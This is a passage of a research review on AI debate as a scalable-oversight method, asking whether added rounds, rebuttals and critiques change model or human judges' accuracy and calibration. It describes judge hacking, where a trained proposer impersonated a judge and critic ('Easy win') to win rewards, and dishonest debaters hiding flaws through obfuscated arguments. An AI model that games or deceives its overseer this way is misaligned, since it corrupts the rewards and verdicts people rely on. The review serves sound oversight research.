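Much of the evidence for and against debate does not address calibration. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 comparison across nine tasks mainly reports accuracy. Elasky and colleagues relied mainly on macro-F1 in their experiments on code and grid puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues relied mainly on MCC in their 2026 training study. All three measures treat a wrong verdict at 51% confidence the same as one at 99%. This matters most for the training study, which used the judge's vote share as the reward, so a confident error had a stronger effect on training than a hesitant one.

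Khan's, Rahman's and Carro's teams compared calibration or confidence between protocols, or before and after a complete debate, so their experiments cannot isolate the effect of a single later round. The closest evidence comes from the copy of GPT-4-Turbo that Khan's team used to choose the most persuasive draft of each speech. As the rounds went on, it gave lower probabilities to drafts for the wrong answer and higher probabilities to drafts for the right one. It rated individual drafts and did not give final verdicts, but the ratings suggest that later speeches can shift a judge's confidence towards the truth even when its accuracy does not improve.

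## What happens to verdicts when rounds are added

Extra rounds rarely make the judge more accurate when the debaters have not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Researchers have added or removed rounds with human and model judges, on hidden stories, exam questions, code and grid puzzles, and most found no significant difference. But some tests were too small to detect a modest improvement.

### One exchange, then two, with human judges

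Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran one of the first tests in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 14 freelance writers to argue for the right or wrong answer to questions from a draft of QuALITY. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

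Quotations helped, but adding arguments to them did not. On the roughly half of questions where the wrong answer met both of the researchers' criteria for a tempting distractor, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

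In the earlier study by Parrish and colleagues, the writers argued independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. The researchers suggested that debate might need more than one turn to be useful, and tested this later the same year. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) had ten writers attack the existing arguments. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

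The researchers chose the 16 most accurate of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, they also answered twice but saw no arguments. They could abstain, which paid off for anyone less than 60% sure under the first of two payment schemes and less than 75% sure under the second.

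| Judges saw | Abstain below | Correct, 1st → 2nd judgement | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% → 74.8% | 17.1% → 17.5% | 8.0% → 7.7% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.8% → 72.2% | 20.4% → 20.7% | 6.8% → 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 63.3% → 66.7% | 13.7% → 13.7% | 23.0% → 19.6% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% | 60.6% → 64.7% | 13.3% → 13.3% | 26.1% → 22.0% |

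The counter-arguments had almost no effect with the 60% threshold. With the 75% threshold, judges who read them gave 4.1 points more correct answers in their second judgement, with no increase in wrong answers. But judges who saw no arguments also improved by 3.4 points, so most of the gain probably came from judging a second time. When abstentions were excluded, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments, the second judgement or the payment scheme.

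These results are weak grounds for dismissing later rounds. The reported statistics imply that the analysis included only 13 judges, all of whom could read parts of the story, unlike the judges in the later QuALITY experiments. New writers also wrote the counter-arguments in response to fixed texts, and the original writers could not reply.

### Judges who stopped too early

The human debates run by Michael and colleagues suggest that another round can sometimes prevent a mistake. Judges decided when to stop, and human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for human consultancies. Of the debates that judges got wrong, 25% had ended after a single round. Another 8% had ended immediately after the judge switched to the other answer, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning.

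These percentages are based on only about 24 mistakes, since judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. Six of the mistakes came after a single round and two after a late switch. The percentages also don't show that stopping early raised the error rate, because the researchers did not report how many correct verdicts came after one round. Even with that number, the effect of length would be unclear, because easy questions probably led to shorter debates.

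There is still good reason to think some judges stopped too soon. A judge who stopped after the openings never saw either debater challenge the other's claims. The researchers suggested requiring at least one more round after the openings and after any change of mind.

The scoring rule gave judges some reason to stop early. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each decision to continue. For a judge who had put 80% on the right answer, another round improved the score only if it raised that figure above about 83%. In human debates, the logarithmic term rose by 0.09 per round on average, nearly twice the penalty. That average includes the openings, however, so the gain from a second or third round could be much lower. Debates between GPT-4 debaters ran longer, at 3.8 rounds, but the average gain per round was about zero.

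### From one round to six with model judges

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds in debates and consultancies on QuALITY, up to a maximum of six. In debate, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about level. In consultancy, accuracy improved with more rounds.

The model judges therefore got nearly everything they could use from the two openings with verified quotations, without any replies. The number of rounds also affects the comparison between debate and consultancy. At the team's standard length of three rounds, debate was no longer improving but consultancy still was, so a one-round comparison might have shown a larger lead for debate.

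Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test in their 2024 comparison, cutting sessions from three rounds to one, and found no significant change in judge accuracy in debate or consultancy. The debate result agrees with Khan's and extends it beyond a single reading test. The consultancy result differs from Khan's, perhaps because the tasks differed or because the experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* were also equally accurate after one and two rounds, but the researchers had trained those debaters to persuade the judge.

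In one experiment with untrained debaters, a second round clearly made the verdicts worse. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used debate to grade school essays on qualities such as organisation and style. An advocate described an essay's strengths, a sceptic described its weaknesses and a judge gave a score. Adding a second round lowered the judge's agreement with human graders on eight of the ten qualities, in one case from 0.64 to 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Keramati and colleagues suspected that longer debates go off topic and contradict themselves. But they ran each configuration only once, and agreeing with a human grader about style is a different task from finding which of two answers is true.

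### Letting the judge ask questions

Khan's team found no benefit from letting human or model judges ask questions in debates on QuALITY, although questions might help a judge direct a longer debate to the point that matters. Elasky and colleagues also tried questions in preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect on accuracy, and left questions out of their main experiments.

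Michael and colleagues let their judges comment in every round but ran no debates without comments, so their results cannot show whether the comments helped. In consultancy, where no opponent can supply what the consultant leaves out, careful questioning sometimes drew out the decisive passage. But Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded from their mathematics experiment that questions may also make a model judge easier to manipulate.

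### How small an effect the experiments could detect

"No significant effect" can describe a precise estimate close to zero or an imprecise estimate of almost anything. The number of questions makes much of the difference. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each task. If a judge is right 75% of the time, the standard error of its score on one task is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 128) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

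Comparing one round with three involves two such scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 × √2 = 5.4 points. An experiment has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level if the true effect is about 2.8 times that standard error, or 15 points. Most of debate's accuracy gains on tasks with no hidden text are smaller, so a single task of this size could easily miss a useful benefit from later rounds.

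Comparing accuracy after one round and after three is more precise if the judge answers the same questions both times. It will get many of the easy ones right both times and many of the hard ones wrong both times. Those questions cancel out, so only verdicts that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right add to the uncertainty. If 15% of 128 verdicts change and the two kinds of change nearly balance, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.15 / 128), or 3.4 percentage points.

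Pooling several tasks helps further because it adds questions. The table uses the sizes of Kenton's task groups as examples, and its last two columns give the true effect that an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Questions | Standard error of one score | Detectable effect, independent scores | Detectable effect, paired questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (one task) | 3.8 points | 15.2 points | 9.6 points |
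| 384 (three tasks with a hidden text) | 2.2 points | 8.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 640 (five text-only tasks, nothing hidden) | 1.7 points | 6.8 points | 4.3 points |

The paired figures assume that 15% of verdicts change between right and wrong. The comparison would be more precise if fewer verdicts changed. Pooling tasks can hide differences between them. If rebuttals raised accuracy by 5 points on logic exercises and lowered it by 5 points on trivia, the pooled effect could be zero.

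Suppose that three rounds were 1 point better than one round on 640 paired questions. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. The difference would not be statistically significant, but the interval would still include a 4-point gain, which might well justify the extra rounds. A researcher could conclude that later rounds are useless only if the interval excluded every gain large enough to matter.

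### One critique, with and without rebuttals

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues come closest to directly testing how added rounds affect verdicts. The judge saw full debates, which had two rounds of speeches after the critic's opening, and shorter versions that stopped at the opening. Both versions concerned the same solution, so each verdict on a full debate can be compared with the verdict on its shorter version.

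For the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict after the full debate as after the critic's opening in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ significantly between the two. With the large Qwen pair, for example, the whole gain came from the opening. Macro-F1 was 0.661 when the judge saw only the solution, 0.846 after the opening and 0.833 after the full debate.

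The team reported how many verdicts changed and how much the error rate changed. From these figures we can calculate how many verdicts the rebuttals corrected and how many they changed from right to wrong. The intervals in the last column are approximate.

| Debater and judge | Cases | Same verdict | Became right | Became wrong | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
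| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 96.3% | 14 | 22 | −0.8 (−2.0 to +0.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 99.2% | 1 | 0 | +0.8 (only one change) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 119 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 | +0.8 (−3.5 to +5.2) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 93.6% | 37 | 26 | +1.1 (−0.5 to +2.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 | 86.6% | 67 | 65 | +0.2 (−2.1 to +2.5) |

The large Qwen pair gives the most informative result. So few of its verdicts changed that the standard error is only 0.6 points, and the interval excludes an accuracy gain of more than about half a point. The Opus result is much less precise and is compatible with a gain of 5 points. Across all five pairs, rebuttals changed 123 of 3,185 verdicts from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong, a net gain of 0.2 points (interval roughly −0.7 to +1.2). Three of the pairs worked on largely the same programming problems,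 so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

These figures cover rebuttals that follow a critique, so they do not show that a judge can do without any reply. The critique can be detailed; in one debate, the critic's opening traced five test inputs through the program. Khan's one-round debates had no replies, and their results are better evidence that a model judge can do about as well from two opposed openings alone, at least on QuALITY.

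Some verdicts went from right to wrong because the judge tended to invent bugs, not because the rebuttals were misleading. Elasky and colleagues found cases from the large Qwen pair in which the judge accepted a solution after the critic's opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though both debaters considered it correct. With a simpler judge prompt, macro-F1 was 0.847 both with and without rebuttals, so the small loss under the original prompt may have little to do with the rebuttals.

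A later speech can also contain the decisive point without changing the verdict. In the gpt-oss debate about the program that failed when its input was zero, the critic raised that case in its final speech, but the judge argued against an objection from an earlier speech instead.

For the small Qwen pair, rebuttals barely changed overall accuracy but shifted the errors toward wrong acceptances. Rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 from acceptance to rejection. The share of verdicts that wrongly accepted a solution rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, while the share that wrongly rejected one fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. A developer using the verdicts as rewards would therefore have rewarded more bad solutions.

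Extra speeches had a similar but larger effect in consultancy on the grid puzzles. When the proposer defended its solution, the Opus judge wrongly rejected far fewer solutions (2.5% of verdicts, down from 21.0%) but wrongly accepted more (27.7%, up from 16.0%). The Gemini judge's errors shifted in the same direction. Total errors fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, but neither judge's reduction is statistically significant with about 120 puzzles. In Khan's consultancies, however, longer sessions made consultants with wrong answers less persuasive. The results may differ because Khan's judges could question the consultant between speeches, whereas the grid-puzzle judges could only read the proposer's defence.

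## Why later rounds can carry information that verdicts do not show

A rebuttal changes a verdict only if it contains something new, the judge takes it into account, and its effect outweighs what the judge already believed. Most experiments on extra rounds measured only accuracy, so they cannot show which condition was not met when accuracy stayed flat. The rebuttal may have added nothing new, the judge may have missed its point, or the judge may have become more or less confident without changing its answer.

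### A rebuttal that changes confidence but not the verdict

Suppose a judge reads the openings of 120 debates and, in each one, gives its preferred answer odds of 3:1, or 75% confidence. If the judge is well calibrated, it is right in 90 debates and wrong in 30.

In each debate, the judge then reads a rebuttal that either supports or counts against the judge's preferred answer. Suppose the rebuttals support 60 of the 90 right answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Support is twice as common for right answers as for wrong ones, so a favourable rebuttal doubles the odds that the answer is right, from 3:1 to 6:1. An unfavourable rebuttal is half as common for right answers as for wrong ones, so it halves the original odds to 1.5:1.

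| Rebuttal | Debates | Right verdicts | New odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the preferred answer | 70 | 60 | 6:1 | 86% |
| Counts against it | 50 | 30 | 1.5:1 | 60% |

The judge never changes its verdict, so accuracy stays at 75%. But the Brier score improves from 0.188 to 0.171, because the judge is now more confident in the verdicts that are more often right. A supervisor who can check only 50 verdicts can now pick the 50 with low confidence and find 20 of the 30 errors. Before the rebuttals, every verdict had the same confidence, so checking 50 at random would have found about 12.

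Accuracy improves only if a rebuttal can outweigh the openings. If rebuttals changed the odds by a factor of four, an unfavourable one would turn 3:1 into 3:4, the judge would switch, and accuracy would rise to 80%. A judge that is 98% confident after the openings has odds of 49:1, so a rebuttal would have to change the odds by a factor of more than 49 to change the verdict. Verdicts from an overconfident judge, such as the GPT-4-Turbo judge on QuALITY, are therefore a poor way to detect information in later speeches.

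A later round can also worsen a judge's calibration without changing its accuracy. Suppose the rebuttal repeats the opening, but the judge treats it as fresh evidence of the same strength. The judge's odds go from 3:1 to 9:1 and its confidence rises from 75% to 90%, but it is still right 75% of the time. Its Brier score worsens from 0.188 to 0.210.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the judge's probabilities before and after the rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts, and rebuttals seldom changed those in the pairs that benefited from debate. This comparison does not show whether the rebuttals made the judge's confidence more or less accurate.

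### Why an ideal judge does not get worse

An ideal judge adjusts its confidence in an answer according to how often each possible transcript occurs when the answer is right and when it is wrong. Reading another speech cannot make such a judge less accurate on average, because the judge could always ignore it and keep its earlier verdict.

If the judge gives one of two answers probability p, its verdict is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). New evidence can raise or lower p, but the average of the possible new values equals the old one. Because max(p, 1 − p) is V-shaped, spreading the values out either raises average accuracy or leaves it unchanged.

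Even an ideal judge normally changes some right verdicts to wrong ones. In the example with a factor of four, the judge corrects 24 wrong verdicts but also changes 18 right ones to wrong. Only a net loss is therefore a sign of a problem.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse as a judge in the longer debates run by Khan and colleagues. If the decline was not due to chance, the most likely cause is a limit in the judge, such as losing track of a long text or trusting the wrong debater. Or the debaters may have written weaker openings when they knew they would speak again. In that case, the argument about the ideal judge would not apply, because it requires the longer transcript to contain the shorter one unchanged.

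### Testing the explanations

Kenton and colleagues (2024) suggested that the opening arguments alone may settle QuALITY questions, which would leave later rounds little to add. This is only part of the explanation, because GPT-4-Turbo was still much less accurate after a debate than when it could read the whole story. Later rounds gave the debater with the right answer more chances to find the decisive passage, but in the debates that human judges got wrong, that debater had often failed to find it.

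The GPT-4 debaters of 2023 often repeated earlier quotations, which give an ideal judge no reason to change its mind when it sees them again.

In one experiment from the original debate paper, every turn did add evidence. Irving and colleagues hid images of handwritten digits from the judge, a small image classifier. Two debaters, which chose their moves by computer search, argued for different digits and took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not fake. The table gives the judge's accuracy.

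| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Longer debates led to better verdicts, but the researchers trained a separate judge for each number of pixels, which may account for some of the gain. Two more pixels also helped much less when the liar had to commit to a digit at the start. A clear early commitment can therefore provide some of the benefit of later turns.

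A judge's preference for longer arguments is a less likely explanation for the flat results in two-sided debates. Khan's and Kenton's teams limited each speech to 150 words, so an extra round lengthened both sides' arguments about equally. Length matters more when one side can write freely. In preliminary training runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem.

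There is little evidence that the false side generally becomes more persuasive as an untrained debate goes on. On QuALITY, the model that rated draft speeches for Khan's team rated arguments for the wrong answer as less convincing in later rounds. The small Qwen judge tested by Elasky and colleagues accepted more wrong programs after rebuttals, but it also accepted more correct ones, so the rebuttals may just have made it more likely to accept programs, whether or not they were correct.

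### Twenty-four debates that the judge got wrong

The best evidence that judges fail to use good arguments comes from the 24 misjudged debates that Kenton and colleagues examined. The table gives the full breakdown of causes.

| Main cause of the error | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| The judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| The judge overlooked part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| The debater with the right answer argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
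| The question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| The judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

The judge's own mistakes account for 14 of the 24 errors. In the logic debates, the losing debater had often already named the flaw, so another round would probably have repeated information the judge had failed to use. Another round would have been more likely to help in the three debates where the right side argued poorly. It might also have helped in some of the ambiguous debates, if the debaters had used it to settle what the question meant.

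It is harder to say how much of the unused information came from rebuttals. The two answer options in PrOntoQA were chains of reasoning, so a debater could have attacked the false chain in its opening, before its opponent had spoken.

The analysis also covers only failures, so it cannot show how often a rebuttal prevented a wrong verdict. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was judging copies of itself rather than stronger models. Still, the analysis shows that a flat result does not necessarily mean the debaters had nothing useful to say. The gpt-oss judge that answered a valid objection with an invented rule is a later example of the same failure.

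### The theoretical case for longer debates

In theory, longer debates allow the same weak judge to settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues argued this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that reads the question and the debaters' statements, then answers yes or no. One debater argues for yes and the other for no. The algorithm must run in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

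| Statements in the debate | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions it can answer alone: H(q) | P |
| One, by Alice | Questions with an answer it can check: some x makes H(q, x) say yes | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | Questions with an answer that survives every objection: some x makes H(q, x, y) say yes for every y | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Questions a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

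One problem in PSPACE is to count the primes below a very large number. In a small version, the limit is one million. The true count is 78,498, but Alice claims 78,499. She also has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her false total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to do some addition and test that number instead of a million.

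Three splits would narrow the disagreement to a range of 125,000 numbers, but the judge's accuracy would stay at chance until the final check, when it would jump to 100%. An experiment that compared one round with three would find no benefit from the extra rounds, even though the final check depends on them.

In a debate on an everyday question, the judge's opinion may instead change with every reply. In the vacation example, the passport problem and the expedited service each reverse the judge's preference. Irving's team therefore wanted the debate to end when one agent resigns because it no longer believes it can change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure.

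*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about a large code change. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the coder traces the function to show that it does not. The reviewer disputes one library call in the trace. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge now only needs to look up the version number rather than understand the whole change.

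These debates can be short because they follow one line of argument and ignore the rest. Strong debaters choose the line on which the answer depends, so the result is evidence about the arguments they did not explore. A debater that abandons its line has to lose. For example, if Alice recommends Alaska and then answers an objection by proposing Hawaii instead, Bob should win.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

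The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is, and a dishonest opponent can exploit this. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it while running debates between people, mostly on physics questions. In their structured format, the debaters broke each answer into smaller claims, chose one disputed claim to pursue in each round, and won or lost on the last claim.

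Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which. Splitting the range again creates the same difficulty. After ten splits there are 1,024 ranges, and an honest debater that guesses at every step has a tiny chance of ending at one that contains a factor. In almost every debate, the final claim will therefore be true and the dishonest debater will win.

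Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments about factoring. They were more worried by the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 steps each when less than half expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 steps each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the argument has a 26% chance of containing an error. The dishonest debater can therefore plausibly claim that an honest argument probably has a flaw somewhere.

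More rounds don't solve this problem, because each round follows only one branch. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about later theoretical work, explains that if neither debater knows which step is wrong, the honest one has to check them all, so following a single branch no longer saves work. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments small enough to search, or robust enough to hold up despite a few mistakes.

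### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, separately and in combination. The prover then chooses one subclaim for the next round and labels the estimator's probability for it as too high, too low or about right. This repeats until the last round, when human judgement decides a simple claim.

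The prover earns a reward in each round where the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent and the prover has correctly predicted the direction of the error. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50%. A prover that had predicted the 90% was too high would earn the reward. Rewards grow from round to round, so an estimator whose inconsistency is found in a late round loses more than it gained earlier.

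If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false while giving the whole argument a 100% chance of failing. The prover then has to attack one of the ten probabilities. The subclaim it chooses is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and by about 1 point if the prover does the same in the next round. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

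The estimator could abuse this freedom by casting slight doubt on every step of a correct argument. The protocol is therefore useful only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, if two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, at least a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10.

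An honest prover can win against any estimator if the argument is stable and the prover understands it. An honest estimator can win on average, using comparable computing power, against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some true but unstable arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen's team suggested that debaters could handle mathematical claims separately, with computer-checked proofs.

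The 2025 version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which the team corrected in July 2026. In the corrected theorem, the upper limit on the estimator's work includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the theorem's guarantee is practical only if each step has very few. The guarantee also applies to average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate as long as the rewards make truthful answers the best policy overall.

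Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the protocol by training small Llama models on QuALITY. They updated the estimator to improve its Brier score and trained the prover with reinforcement learning, while larger commercial models checked the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

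Guan and Hou attributed the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, rather than to model size. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters and struggled to break claims down at all. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscation, and Guan and Hou did not think their result refuted the theory.

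### Reading the whole transcript

The debates in most accuracy experiments lack the features that make depth useful in theory. Debaters do not have to narrow their disagreement with each reply, and they can repeat themselves or change the subject. The judge reads everything and forms an overall impression instead of checking the last disputed step. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that the original proposal was stricter in this respect, but found that judging full transcripts was already useful. Barnes and Christiano had introduced structured rounds because dishonest debaters in free-form debates were evasive and steered attention away from their weak points.

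The flat results from adding rounds are therefore weak evidence against the theory, and better evidence that untrained models do not produce this kind of narrowing by themselves. The theory also needs a judge that is reliable on the final step, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on short logical inferences in PrOntoQA raise doubts about that. The model might have done better if asked to check one inference instead of a whole debate.

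The theoretical guarantees also assume the debaters have learned to debate well, which prompted models have not. Kenton and colleagues called the lack of improvement with more rounds a mildly negative sign for debate. But they thought the result might differ after training, if models learned to use later rounds to attack what their opponents had just said.

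## Extra rounds when debaters are optimised to win

When debaters are rewarded in training for winning a judge's verdicts, they learn whatever wins. They may get better at solving problems, or they may learn judge hacking, which is winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. An extra round that stops hacking from being rewarded can be valuable even if it would have changed few verdicts before training.

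Suppose 20 of a model's first 1,000 answers are wrong but fool the judge with a trick. A critique that exposes the trick every time raises the judge's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which most experiments on finished debates would miss. Suppose also that each training update multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. If answers that use the trick receive an average reward of 0.95 and other answers receive 0.70, the trick spreads from 2% of answers to about 90% in 20 updates. If a critique cuts the reward for using the trick to 0.20, the trick soon disappears.

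The finding that extra rounds made little difference in finished debates therefore doesn't show whether they help in training. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, explicitly leaves open whether rebuttals have value in training.

### Early training experiments

Radhakrishnan described one of the first attempts to train debaters to win in a 2023 Anthropic research update. Models in earlier Anthropic work had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan had each debater write a single speech without seeing the other's. The debaters, versions of Claude 2, were trained with reinforcement learning to convince a judge that could not read the QuALITY story, while the judge learned to predict the correct answers.

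Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge given no arguments stayed at about 67%, even with training. But accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' skill, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They had a small Llama 3 model write two versions of a speech, played out the debate from each, and trained the model to prefer the version that left their calibrated judge more confident in the model's side. The model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the training did not use the correct answers. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar gain.

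The debaters seem to have become more informative. By the end of training, they quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted 70% fewer and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' strategies that worked on the training judge also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge much more reliably than the consultants' did.

Replies to the opponent contributed little. Judges did just as well with one-round debates, for which the researchers trained separate models. When the judge read two consultants' speeches side by side, accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% in debate, even though neither consultant had seen the other's speeches. Training improved these debates mainly by strengthening the evidence on each side.

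### A mathematics model and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported a more direct test of added speeches. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. They froze the judge, so it could not learn to resist new tricks.

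The study compared three protocols: the proposer's answer alone, the answer with a critique, and the answer with a critique and a rebuttal. The proposer and the critic each received their share of the judge's eight votes as a reward, and the rebuttal received the same reward as the proposer's answer.

To estimate how much the model could learn from perfect rewards, the researchers replaced the judge in a fourth training run with a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other runs, they used correct answers only to measure progress.

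The same model plays both roles with different prompts, and reasons privately before each speech. For each problem, the training program picks one speech at random. It generates the earlier speeches once, then samples several versions of the chosen speech and plays each debate to the end. It uses the resulting rewards to decide which version to reinforce. A solution can therefore get a higher reward because the proposer can defend it later, which is one way a rebuttal can affect the answers themselves.

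### What a critique changed

The critique raised peak accuracy on held-out problems by about 2 percentage points.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees the answer only | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the answer and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critique raised peak accuracy by 2 points, which closed about 45% of the gap between the answer-only run and the run with correct answers. The difference was larger after the peak. With the answer alone, rewards kept rising while the proposer's accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critique, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. Avoiding this later decline may matter more than the extra 2 points, because a developer without correct answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

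One of the answer-only solutions shows that the proposer had learned to add imaginary comments from the judge and a critic. In the problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may receive it later in the afternoon. The proposer's imaginary comments included "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted the answer.

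About 90% of answers contained such impersonation by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When the proposer faced a critic, it did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The critic found some genuine errors. In one problem, the proposer had to minimise an expression and based its answer on a value that the variables could not reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the objection and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution about a geometric sequence, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

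The evidence that debate had the higher peak is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues estimated the probability at 99.87%, but they acknowledged that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They also pooled three answer-only runs and four debate runs, and had only one run with correct answers. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted half of each batch to the proposer's solutions, so some of the delay in judge hacking may come from slower training rather than the critic.

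An opponent with a reason to find errors helped, but two other changes that should have made judging easier did not. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. When the proposer had to set out its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy reached a lower peak and later fell sharply.

Judge hacking also seems to carry over from one problem to another more easily than mathematical skill does. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, it scored much better on training problems than on held-out ones, but the gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge's verdicts. The researchers suggest that a model judge may have the same weaknesses on many problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model that finds a trick that works on a few problems can quickly learn to use it on others.

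### Rebuttals and a weakened judge

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal brought no advantage over the critique alone, because the critique had already kept the judge's performance stable.

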